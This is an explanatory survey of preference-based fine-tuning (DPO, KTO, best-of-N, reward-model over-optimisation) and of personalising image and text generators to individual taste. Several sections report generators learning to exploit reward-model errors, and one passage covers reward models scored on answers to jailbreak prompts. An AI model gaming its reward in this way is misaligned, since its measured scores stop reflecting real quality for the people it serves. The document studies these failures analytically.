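To avoid generating several candidates for every user, a developer can generate them once, keep the best and fine-tune the generator to imitate them. Nie and colleagues did this with prompts from user conversations. For each prompt, they picked a suitable model, generated several replies and kept the best one if its score passed a threshold. Some replies came from models with 405 billion parameters, although Meta deployed only the 70-billion-parameter versions. The team rebuilt the collection for every new version of the chatbot because an old model's best replies are less informative about the current one. This training method is stable and simple, but it gives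 the generator no examples of answers labelled as bad.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the rearranged formula above, r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of q gives a loss that a developer can compute from comparisons alone:

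−log σ(β log(p(winner)/p₀(winner)) − β log(p(loser)/p₀(loser))).

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The researchers found that the text could degenerate without this weighting. With models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO on sentiment control, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

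In this loss, β determines how far the model must move from the reference model to predict a given preference. With β = 0.1, the two logarithms must differ by 10 to predict a 73% preference, so the winner's probability relative to the loser's must be about 22,000 times what it was under the reference model. Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, a 10% change on each of a little over 100 tokens is enough to produce this increase.

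DPO suits a developer with a fixed set of reliable comparisons and a limited budget. But the compared outputs often come from an older model, so they give no direct information about the new outputs the policy produces as it trains. DPO also needs p(y), the probability of an output, which a text model computes token by token. Diffusion models don't provide this probability for a finished image, so they need an approximation.

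### Training from single thumbs

DPO compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, so it cannot use a thumbs-up on a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for such data. The loss is called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

Write ℓ(y) for log(p(y)/p₀(y)), which is positive when the policy gives an output more probability than the reference model did. The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models. The losses are

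thumbs up: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(ℓ(y) − z))),

thumbs down: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − ℓ(y)))),

where λ_D and λ_U are weights for desirable and undesirable outputs. Training pushes liked outputs above the reference point and disliked ones below it. A crude change that makes the policy diverge everywhere also raises z, so it achieves little. Very large positive or negative values of ℓ(y) − z have almost no effect on training, which means that KTO largely ignores mislabelled examples but can also ignore hard ones that matter. KTO does not aim at exactly the same optimum q, although it uses the same ratio to the reference model.

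The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the desirable examples have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. For a task such as preventing toxic replies, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight.

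In one test, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO on the same data. Training with KTO on only one of the two answers in each pair still gave 50.0%. In another test, KTO did at least as well as DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. However, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in these experiments came from splitting comparisons into a liked winner and a disliked loser. With real user ratings, changing λ_D cannot recover the opinions of users who never click.

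The researchers recommend KTO for yes/no data, especially when one of the two answers is scarce. They expect DPO to work better on comparisons with little noise or contradiction. KTO remains in use. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as well suited to limited or imbalanced feedback, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code.

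### What one company combined

Production systems can combine several methods. Nie and colleagues describe chatbots trained first by fine-tuning on best-of-N winners, then with DPO on a small set of comparisons, and then with reinforcement learning. The team used DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems and relied on reinforcement learning for engagement. They found the models that predicted thumbs ratings and continued chats too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning, so they used them only as extra scores when choosing best-of-N winners. This is one company's account of a social chat product, and a developer of a medical or coding assistant might reasonably order things differently.

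### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A pooled reward model trained on their comparisons gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. This lead correctly reflects how often people choose A, but it would be the same if every user weakly preferred A.

Training with a lower β can turn a modest majority for A in the data into a much larger one in the outputs. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the best policy produces A 60% of the time at β = 1, 84% at β = 0.25, and 98% at β = 0.1.

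Keeping the 60–40 mix does not help much either, because the policy has no information about who is asking. A random user would get their preferred answer 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving A satisfies 60% of users and never the other 40%.

When there are more than two possible answers, pooling people's comparisons can favor an answer that most of them like less than another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared.

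Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most users prefer A to B. Without C, A would rank first, so a developer can change how outputs rank against each other by adding or removing other outputs. Raters can also change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely placed C above B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

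Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose including the information takes one point of benefit from each of the 80% who don't need it and gives twenty points to each of the other 20%. The average user gains 3.2 points, yet 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. Training on scores with squared error would recover the average benefit if people reported their benefit on a common scale. Star scores can do this only roughly, because they stop at five.

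The same problem arises when ratings conflict because raters were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, and a model trained on the full dataset did so in 25%.

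They then trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the best version preferred the harmful answer in 13% of pairs. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary pooled model. The predicted ranges were also wider when the data mixed the two instructions, so a developer can use the width of the ranges to find unrecorded disagreement.

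### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when, past some point, the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. Measuring this with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in their place and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a policy against the smaller models.

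True reward rose and then fell, and the researchers fitted simple formulas to the curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward was close to d(a − bd), where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(a − b log d), and the same change in quality required far more KL divergence, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other.

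Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks in true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than guessing. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the true reward at any distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

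Part of the effect comes from selecting outputs whose scores are too high by chance. If a score is true quality plus independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an output that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. This explains why gains are smaller than the reward model predicts, but not why quality would fall, since higher scores would still mean better outputs on average. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse at the top of the scale, for instance because the policy produces outputs unlike any that people judged.

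Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. With a weak KL constraint, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then declined. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, deteriorated soonest. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking pairs indicated which version wrote the best summaries, so developers need to judge the outputs to know when to stop training.

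Newer work connects the stopping point to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that with M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. This resembles picking the best of many random draws. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.5 and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less, and the developer needs enough data to recognise the best draw.

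The researchers tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward with clean labels, and about 95% when a third of the labels were random errors. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. According to the theory, using 500 times as many comparisons justifies roughly doubling the KL limit and increases the achievable gain by about 40%. The raters were simulated and the researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers, so the result still needs testing with people and with full training runs.

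Nie and colleagues saw over-optimisation in a live product. For most versions of their chatbot, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's in 50% to 65% of cases. For version 12, this win rate rose to 70.7% on conversations with users but fell to 43.7% on internal test conversations. In the A/B test, the breadth of engagement hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of conversations, as a warning.

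Unwanted habits can also come from the prompts. When the same team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so the team also had to clean the prompts. A developer who sees a style spreading during training should check both the rewards and the prompts before changing β.

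## Fitting an image generator to one person's taste

Methods for fitting an image generator to one person's taste mostly reuse parts of the methods for fitting it to people in general, which start from a reward model trained on many people's preferences. ImageReward (2023) was trained on about 137,000 comparisons by expert annotators. PickScore (2023) was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices by users of a web app, who typed their own prompts and picked the better of two pictures. The second version contains more than a million comparisons from about 5,000 people and records who made each choice, so researchers now use it to study individual taste.

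PickScore builds on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn a picture and a text into embeddings that lie close together when the text describes the picture. Training on the comparisons moved the chosen pictures closer to their prompts than the rejected ones, and the score measures this closeness.

Maerten and colleagues tested pooled models on pictures from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. They had each model predict which of two pictures an individual had rated higher. HPSv3, from 2025, did best and was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 59.8% for ImageReward. An aesthetic scorer from 2022 that ignores the prompt was right 51.1% of the time, barely above chance. The age of the training pictures probably explains part of the gap, because a model trained on early AI pictures learns to spot faults that newer generators seldom produce.

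### Training a diffusion model on scores

Reinforcement learning needs the probability of an output, but a diffusion model can't provide this for a finished picture because countless sequences of denoising steps could produce the same one. Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead treats each step as a decision whose probability is easy to calculate. At each step, the network outputs a slightly cleaner picture and the software adds a little fresh noise, so the result is a draw from a normal distribution centred on the network's output. The reward model scores only the finished picture. Training then raises the probability of every step in a high-scoring run and lowers it for every step in a low-scoring run.

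Suppose the network proposes 0.40 for the brightness of one pixel, and the added noise makes it 0.45. Training then moves the proposal up toward 0.45 if the finished picture scores above average, and down if it scores below. One score has to guide dozens of steps and many thousands of such numbers, so the method needs a great many pictures.

Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, often add no noise after the start. The starting noise determines the whole picture, so the later steps involve no random choices that training could make more or less likely. Flow-GRPO (2025) adds noise to these steps during training, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same. It then applies GRPO to groups of pictures generated from the same prompt.

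When the reward model is a neural network, a developer can also calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and trace this back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This provides much more information per picture than a single score does. But the generator also learns to exploit the reward model's errors faster, because training adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the score, whether or not the pictures improve.

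Direct preference optimisation needs a substitute for log(p(y)/p₀(y)), the term that compares the policy with the reference model. Wallace and colleagues found one in the task that diffusion models originally train on, which is estimating noise. Take a picture y and add a known amount of noise. Let e(y) be the squared error of the policy's estimate of that noise, and e₀(y) the error of the reference model's estimate. If e(y) is smaller, the policy has become better at restoring y, and it will draw pictures like y more often. The loss for one comparison is

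−log σ(−k × [(e(winner) − e₀(winner)) − (e(loser) − e₀(loser))]),

averaged over different amounts of noise, where k grows with β.

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.20 on both pictures, and the policy's is 0.19 on the winner and 0.21 on the loser. The bracket is −0.02, and with k = 50 the policy assigns a probability of 73% to the person's choice. But a policy with errors of 0.21 and 0.23 gets the same bracket and the same loss, even though it has become worse at restoring both pictures. A developer should therefore track the error on preferred pictures separately.

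This version of DPO takes little compute because it generates no new pictures during training. Its weakness is that the pictures in public collections come from older generators. Maerten and colleagues warn that outdated reward models can steer a new generator toward old flaws. The danger is more direct with DPO because the new generator is trained to restore the old pictures themselves.

### Predicting what one person will like

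Maerten and colleagues call their dataset and predictor PAMELA. Of the 5,077 pictures, 1,977 are in artistic styles and 3,100 are photorealistic, showing subjects such as buildings, food and products. The researchers varied style and subject separately to distinguish a liking for a style from a liking for a subject. Fifteen people rated each picture on the slider. The researchers asked them to combine beauty, liking and attraction into one judgement, and did not ask how well the picture matched its prompt.

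The predictor takes five inputs:

- the picture, as an embedding from a ready-made network
- the prompt, as an embedding from the same network
- a description of the picture's subject, style and emotion
- a description of the rater, such as age, gender and experience with art
- a user embedding, which captures tastes that the description of the rater misses

A small network combines them into one predicted rating, and the researchers trained it with squared error. They added two existing sets of ratings, for 12,000 artworks and 30,000 photographs, so that the predictor would not depend too heavily on the look of current generators.

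The researchers choose the five existing users whose embeddings a newcomer borrows by comparing taste profiles. A person's profile is the average of the embeddings of the pictures they have rated, weighted by rating. A user whose cosine similarity to the newcomer is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight.

This profile captures taste only coarsely. If one person rates a landscape 80 out of 100 and a portrait 60, their profile is 57% landscape and 43% portrait. Someone with the opposite ratings gets the reverse, so the two profiles are similar even though the tastes are opposite. Someone who saw mostly portraits gets a portrait-heavy profile even if they didn't like them. Subtracting each person's mean rating first would give the landscape +10 and the portrait −10 for the first person, and the opposite for the second.

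On pairs rated by 27 newcomers, the predictor was right 66.3% of the time, two percentage points better than HPSv3. This lead is fragile because the researchers tried several numbers of rated pictures and reported the one that did best on the test set. With five or ten rated pictures and the same five neighbours, accuracy was about 64%, slightly below HPSv3. With 20 or 25, it was 65.1%. More ratings should not make predictions worse, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

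Another of their tests casts doubt on whether the borrowed embedding helps. Averaged over the three datasets, removing the user embedding raised accuracy for newcomers from 70.6% to 71.9%, but lowered it for people in the training data from 73.1% to 71.2%. A builder could reasonably leave the embedding out until a person has rated enough pictures to train one for them.

Many of the errors are on pairs with nearly equal ratings. If someone gives one picture 71 and another 69, the slider records a preference, although the person may see no real difference. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the researchers excluded pairs whose ratings differed by up to about the distance between neighbouring labels, such as "fair" and "good". Pairs that divided raters remain much harder to predict, with accuracy of only 61% for known users and 55% for newcomers.

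### Searching for a better prompt

The prompt search in this experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that was instructed to vary the lighting, composition, colour, mood and camera settings but keep the subject the same. The search stopped early if the score did not improve for two rounds. A full search generates 100 images, and each new prompt requires a new search.

The researchers ran the same search with two pooled models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, and included the results in their preference study. The values in the last column of the table come from the usual Elo formula.

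| Pictures | Elo score | Expected wins against untouched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, tuned to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA, tuned to another participant | 1038 | 53% |
| Untouched | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Optimising for either pooled model produced worse pictures than not optimising at all. This is striking for HPSv3, which was only two points behind PAMELA at predicting individual choices. That accuracy was measured on pictures that nobody had optimised, whereas a search favours pictures that the reward model overrates. A builder should run the search and show people the results before relying on a reward model.

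PAMELA may have held up partly because some of its training pictures came from Flux 2, the generator family used in the search. A different generator could expose errors that this test did not. The test also provides little evidence about new viewers, since all six viewers were in the training data.

The search also changed what the pictures showed. One prompt described raw concrete walls with fiddle-leaf figs. For one user, two independent runs both turned it into a weathered wall in a mystical forest. For another user it became a city street. Maerten and colleagues treat this consistency as evidence that the predictor had found stable tastes, and it does count against random drift. But nobody had asked for a forest or a street, and the language model had been instructed to keep the subject. A request for floating rocks "inspired by surrealist art" also drifted toward realistic textures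 and lighting. The predictor learned from ratings of beauty, so its training did not teach it to favor images that matched the request. A product needs either a separate check for that match or a way for users to see and edit the rewritten prompt.

### Fifty weights for each person

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, take a different approach and leave the prompt alone. They had a vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, label 50,000 pictures for about 512 attributes, such as art styles, palettes and moods. A second network compressed the labels into 50 dimensions, and a scorer learned to rate any picture on each of them. A person's reward is then a weighted sum,

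r(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + w₅₀s₅₀(y),

where the s values are the 50 scores and the w values belong to that person. The Bradley–Terry loss on the person's past comparisons sets the weights.

Twenty comparisons are too few to determine 50 free weights, so each weight is the sum of a value shared by all users and a personal deviation. A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the person's choices support a larger one. The fitted taste therefore stays close to the average when a person has made few comparisons and can move further from it as they make more.

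The researchers tested this on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding back 50 comparisons from each. The full method, which also retrained the scorer on these users' choices, predicted 77.1% of the held-back choices, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. Retraining the scorer for each newcomer would be impractical, but without it, personal weights still predicted 74.7%, compared with 65.9% for shared weights. In the full method, personal weights improved accuracy by at least 5.5 percentage points in every group, including the 66 people with only 11 to 20 comparisons to learn from.

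That is a much larger benefit than PAMELA's, but the test may have been easier. In the Pick-a-Pic app, the picture a user prefers stays on the screen and a new one replaces the other, so the same picture can appear in several comparisons. If some of these fall in the training data and others in the test, the model only has to recognise a picture that the user has already liked. A fairer test would hold back whole prompts from training. The 631 people were also the most active users, and 390 of them had more than 60 training comparisons each.

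Weights fitted to a person's choices can predict new choices well without describing their taste correctly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers simulated five users who weighed five existing scores, including PickScore and a measure of colourfulness. After 100 comparisons, the fitted weights predicted about 90% of new choices. But for one simulated user, the fitted weight on the aesthetic score was zero instead of 0.11, and the weight on PickScore was 0.44 instead of 0.22. The scores overlap, so different weights can lead to the same choices. A product that used such weights to tell users "you like muted colours" could easily be wrong.

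To draw a picture, the method changes the starting noise and keeps the generator's weights fixed. It generates a picture, calculates which change to the noise would raise the person's reward, makes a small change, and repeats this 30 times. This takes 30 complete generations plus the backward calculations, which also need a lot of memory.

GPT-5.5 then compared the personalised pictures with ordinary ones from Stable Diffusion 3.5, using a written profile of each user's taste, and chose the personalised picture 63.0% of the time. Four general quality scores showed no consistent improvement, which suggests that the method was not just making better pictures for everyone. However, no people judged the pictures. GPT-5.5's instructions also described taste under 21 headings, such as brushstrokes, saturation and mood, which appear to be the same categories that organise the attributes behind the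 reward. This overlap would likely bias the comparison in the method's favour.

### Teaching the generator who is asking

Dang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the generator to take a user embedding as an input alongside the prompt. In the version that Bai and colleagues reproduced for comparison, a large vision-language model produces the embedding from four of a person's past comparisons. The training takes a lot of compute and must be repeated for each new generator. Once it is done, each personalised picture takes little more compute than an ordinary one, which matters for a product that generates millions of them.

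GPT-5.5 preferred pictures from this reproduction to ordinary ones 58.5% of the time, less often than it preferred pictures from the noise search. The reproduction may not be as good as the original, so this gap is weak evidence against fine-tuning. When the researchers only added a written description of the user's taste to the prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the resulting pictures 55.7% of the time.

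People can read and correct written descriptions, an advantage that this test could not measure. ViPer, a 2024 method, asks people to comment in their own words on a set of sample pictures. A language model then extracts the visual qualities they like and dislike, which guide the generator. Writing comments takes more effort than clicking, but a comment such as "too much contrast" includes the reason for a dislike, unlike a low slider position.

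In *PreferThinker*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) infer a description of a person's taste from pictures that person liked and disliked. They asked 100 people which visual elements mattered most, and settled on art style, colour, level of detail, medium and saturation. They then created 80,000 simulated users by assigning each one liked and disliked values for these elements, and generated pictures to match. A vision-language model learned to describe a user's tastes and then score new pictures against that description.

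The model chose the right picture 96.4% of the time for simulated users with a single taste whose profiles were not in the training data, and 65.7% of the time for 894 real Pick-a-Pic users. The pooled model PickScore scored higher on the real users, at 67.9%, though it had trained on Pick-a-Pic. ViPer's scorer was right over 90% of the time for single-taste simulated users and 62.2% of the time for the real ones. Unlike a real person's tastes, a simulated user's tastes are drawn from a list of 288 terms, and the prompt for their preferred pictures contains those terms. A model can therefore choose correctly by recovering a few words.

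Another explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that Pick-a-Pic choices reflect general preferences. People in the app often choose the picture that follows the prompt or has fewer defects, and a pooled model predicts such choices well. But Bai and colleagues found that personal weights beat shared ones on the same dataset by almost eight points, which suggests that the choices also reflect individual taste. Repeated pictures could account for some of that difference. Testing both methods on prompts the user had not rated before would help settle the question.

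| Method | What the user provides | Cost of one picture | Users in the tests | Judge of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search (Maerten and colleagues) | 15 slider ratings from a newcomer | Up to 100 generations | About 200 real raters, six of them in the picture study | People |
| Noise search (Bai and colleagues) | 11 or more comparisons | 30 generations plus backward calculations | 631 real people | GPT-5.5 |
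| Fine-tuned generator (Dang and colleagues, as reproduced) | Four comparisons | About one generation, after costly training | The same 631 people | GPT-5.5 |
| Inferred description (Xu and colleagues) | Some liked and disliked pictures | One generation | 80,000 simulated users and 894 real ones | Example pictures only |

For a small product with no access to the generator's weights, a written description is the cheapest way to start. The prompt search is the only method in the table that people have judged, but it is far too slow for someone waiting for a picture. A developer could run it in advance and train a language model on the winning prompts, so that each later request needs only one rewrite.

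### Midjourney

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, has offered personalisation through several versions. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reports the company's reasoning: a prompt leaves much undecided, and by default the system fills the gaps with preferences that reflect its community's combined tastes and biases. With personalisation, it fills more of them with the user's own preferences.

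At first, users chose between pairs of pictures. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* announced a newer interface that lets them scroll through a list and click the pictures they like. The company expects this to be faster and more accurate, and to spare people the anxiety of head-to-head choices. It also makes the data harder to interpret, because users may have disliked an unclicked picture or just scrolled past it, whereas in a pair they saw and rejected the losing picture.

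The first version of Midjourney's personalisation required at least 200 ratings or likes, and a later release lowered the minimum to 40. Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* describes profiles as fairly stable by 200 ratings, with further improvement at 2,000. V7 then required about 200 ratings before anyone could use it, according to Digital Watch's *Midjourney's V7 debuts with personalization and improved image quality*, and was the first version to turn personalisation on by default. The *V8.1 Community Release Notes* list an unlocked global profile as a requirement, and Midjourney's *Using the Website* states that a global profile from V7 also works with V8.2. A newcomer will probably need to rate between 40 and 200 pictures. More ratings should improve the profile, but Midjourney does not expect anyone to need 10,000.

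Users apply a profile by adding "--p" to a prompt. A setting called stylize controls the profile's strength, from 0 to 1,000 with a default of 100. Profiles also have short codes. Midjourney's *Personalization* explains that anyone who knows another user's code can add it to a prompt and generate images that suit that person's taste. *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025), from niji・journey, a sister product that draws anime, gives an example that combines two codes in one prompt.

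People who would rather not rate anything can make a moodboard, a set of pictures whose style the generator should follow. The board gets a new code whenever a user adds or removes pictures, but old codes still reproduce the old style, even after the user deletes the board, according to Midjourney's *Moodboards*. This makes it easy to repeat a look, but users can't withdraw a style they have shared. Bai and colleagues warn that a person's choices and fitted weights may reveal sensitive information, so a company that offers shareable codes for taste profiles should consider letting users cancel the codes.

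Midjourney uses some ratings to calibrate new versions. Before releasing V8, it asked users to choose the more beautiful of two pictures that had strongly different styles and were made from random community prompts. Its *V8 Rating Party* told them to follow their own taste and skip pairs if they were unsure. Its *Complete Tasks* lists this as a separate task from the one that builds a personal profile, and promises an extra hour of fast computing to each day's top 2,000 raters. If the ranking goes by the number of ratings, the prize encourages people to click without looking closely.

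Midjourney has not published how it turns ratings into a profile, or whether the profile changes the prompt, the generator's inputs or its weights. It also has not published a blind test of how often people prefer pictures made with their own profile to pictures made with a stranger's. Without such a test, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement users see comes from matching their own taste. In the PAMELA study, pictures tuned to someone else's taste also beat untuned ones.

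### Oversaturation, sameness and borrowed taste

The most visible failure is a glossy, oversaturated look. In the prompt searches of Maerten and colleagues, pictures optimised for either pooled model drifted toward it. Those optimised for HPSv3 also varied erratically in style from one round to the next, and those optimised for Q-Align lost realism and stopped matching the prompt. A plausible cause is that better pictures in the training data often had more vivid colours, so the models learned to reward vividness itself. A slight increase in colour may improve a dull picture, but a search keeps increasing it as long as the score rises. To catch this, developers can plot average saturation and contrast for each round and stop when these measures climb but people no longer prefer the newer pictures.

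Loss of variety is harder to notice because each picture may look fine on its own. For one user in the PAMELA study, both runs for the concrete-wall prompt ended with warm late-afternoon light and a high-contrast photographic effect. The user may well like that light, but a system that always picks the highest-scoring image will use it for subjects as different as breakfast tables and battlefields, even if the user prefers it only 60% of the time.

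This drawback matters most to people who generate many pictures and keep one. The writer Gwern argues that such a user needs the best picture in a batch of 100 to be excellent, so winning more than half of random comparisons is the wrong goal. If quality in a batch follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 pictures is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Suppose personalisation raises the average by 0.3 of the original standard deviation but narrows the spread by 20%. The best picture is then only 0.3 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.3 original standard deviations above the old average, so the user keeps a worse picture even though the average one has improved.

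Continued rating can make the narrowing permanent. If a user sees only golden light, their ratings contain no evidence about grey light, and the system can't detect that their taste has changed. Mixing in some pictures made without personalisation, or in deliberately different styles as in Midjourney's V8 rating round, provides that evidence. To measure the narrowing, a developer can generate 20 pictures from the same prompt with different starting noise, calculate the average distance between their embeddings, and compare the result with and without personalisation.

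A pooled model's measure of quality can also reflect one group's taste. When Maerten and colleagues steered pictures toward the average embedding of different age groups, the pictures for younger users were consistently more saturated. They conclude that the preference for saturation in pooled models comes from the dominant groups among the annotators. This is possible, but the experiment does not establish it. The age differences are predictions by their own model, and they neither asked people of different ages to judge the pictures nor compared the ages of HPSv3's raters.

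The concern is still reasonable, because even a large dataset can come from very few raters. The Human Preference Dataset v2, which trained an earlier model in the HPS series, contains 798,000 comparisons from 57 people. That averages 14,000 choices each, so a few raters who prefer bright colours could noticeably affect the scores.

Personalised models can also favour a group's typical taste over the user's own. PAMELA's predictor uses a rater's age and gender, and has to rely on them more when that person has given few ratings. A 70-year-old who loves neon may get muted pictures because other people of that age preferred them. Developers can check for this by comparing the predictor's accuracy for typical and untypical members of each group, and can prevent the most serious errors by letting users withhold their demographic details.

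## Fitting a text generator to one person's preferences

The weighted sum that Bai and colleagues used for pictures also works for text. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) developed a version in which a network learns a set of scores, called reward features, from the choices of many raters, so nobody has to list the relevant qualities in advance. The features are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights. Fitting the model to a new user requires learning only their weights, 32 numbers in a typical experiment, while the network's two billion parameters stay fixed.

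### Reward features

An answer y has d features, φ₁(y) to φ_d(y). One user's reward is r(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + … + w_dφ_d(y), where a negative weight means the user dislikes the feature.

Suppose there are only two features, brevity and warmth, and someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. Answer A gives the steps in two sentences. Answer B gives the same steps at greater length and adds some sympathy. Ana cares more about brevity and Ben more about warmth.

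| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Ana's reward (weights 2 and 1) | Ben's reward (weights 1 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Ana chooses A with probability σ(0.6), or 65%, and Ben chooses B with probability σ(1.2), or 77%. A model that used their average weights, 1.5 and 2, would score A at 1.75 and B at 2.05, so it would choose B for Ana even though she prefers A.

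In practice, the features aren't defined in advance, so training has to learn them together with the raters' weights. Barreto and colleagues replaced the single output of an ordinary reward model with d outputs, one per feature, and gave each rater d weights. They then trained the model and the weights together to reduce the usual comparison loss. The only extra data this requires is an anonymous label showing which rater made each choice.

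For a new user, the software freezes the features and fits only the weights. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical problem with no misleading local optima. Suppose Cara starts with the average weights, which give A a 43% chance of winning, and she chooses A. One training step of size 1 changes her weights to 1.84 and 1.66 and raises A's chance to 53%. But A was both shorter and cooler than B, so it takes more comparisons to tell whether she likes short answers or dislikes warm ones.

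### More raters or more ratings

Developers also have to decide how to spread their budget over raters. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its true average loss over all users. Let m be the number of raters and n the number of comparisons from each. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))],

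where g = log(2/δ). W is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and B is the variance between raters' average losses.

Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces W/n but not B, so with a fixed set of raters the error cannot fall below √(B/m). Adding raters reduces the whole error, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. Suppose W is 0.09 and B is 0.01. With 20 raters making 50 comparisons each, the standard error of the average loss is √((0.09/50 + 0.01)/20), or 0.024. Unlimited comparisons from the same 20 raters would lower it only to 0.022, while 1,000 raters making one comparison each would lower it to 0.010.

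To train reward features, a builder should recruit many raters and ask each for several comparisons. If a rater makes only one choice, almost any feature that differs between the two answers can explain it, so the data can't show which features people share. Taken literally, the formula implies that it is best to collect one comparison from each of as many people as possible, but it applies to a model chosen in advance and doesn't account for the difficulty of finding a good one.

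To test the method, the researchers used about 61,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset called UltraFeedback. The raters were all simulated. Each one liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs, and the network had to learn these properties from the raters' choices. After training on 60 raters, it predicted the choices of 500 new ones.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
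|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 62.6% |

With five or fewer comparisons, the personalised model did worse than the pooled one. A product should therefore start new users at the average weights and move away from them slowly, as Bai and colleagues did with their penalty.

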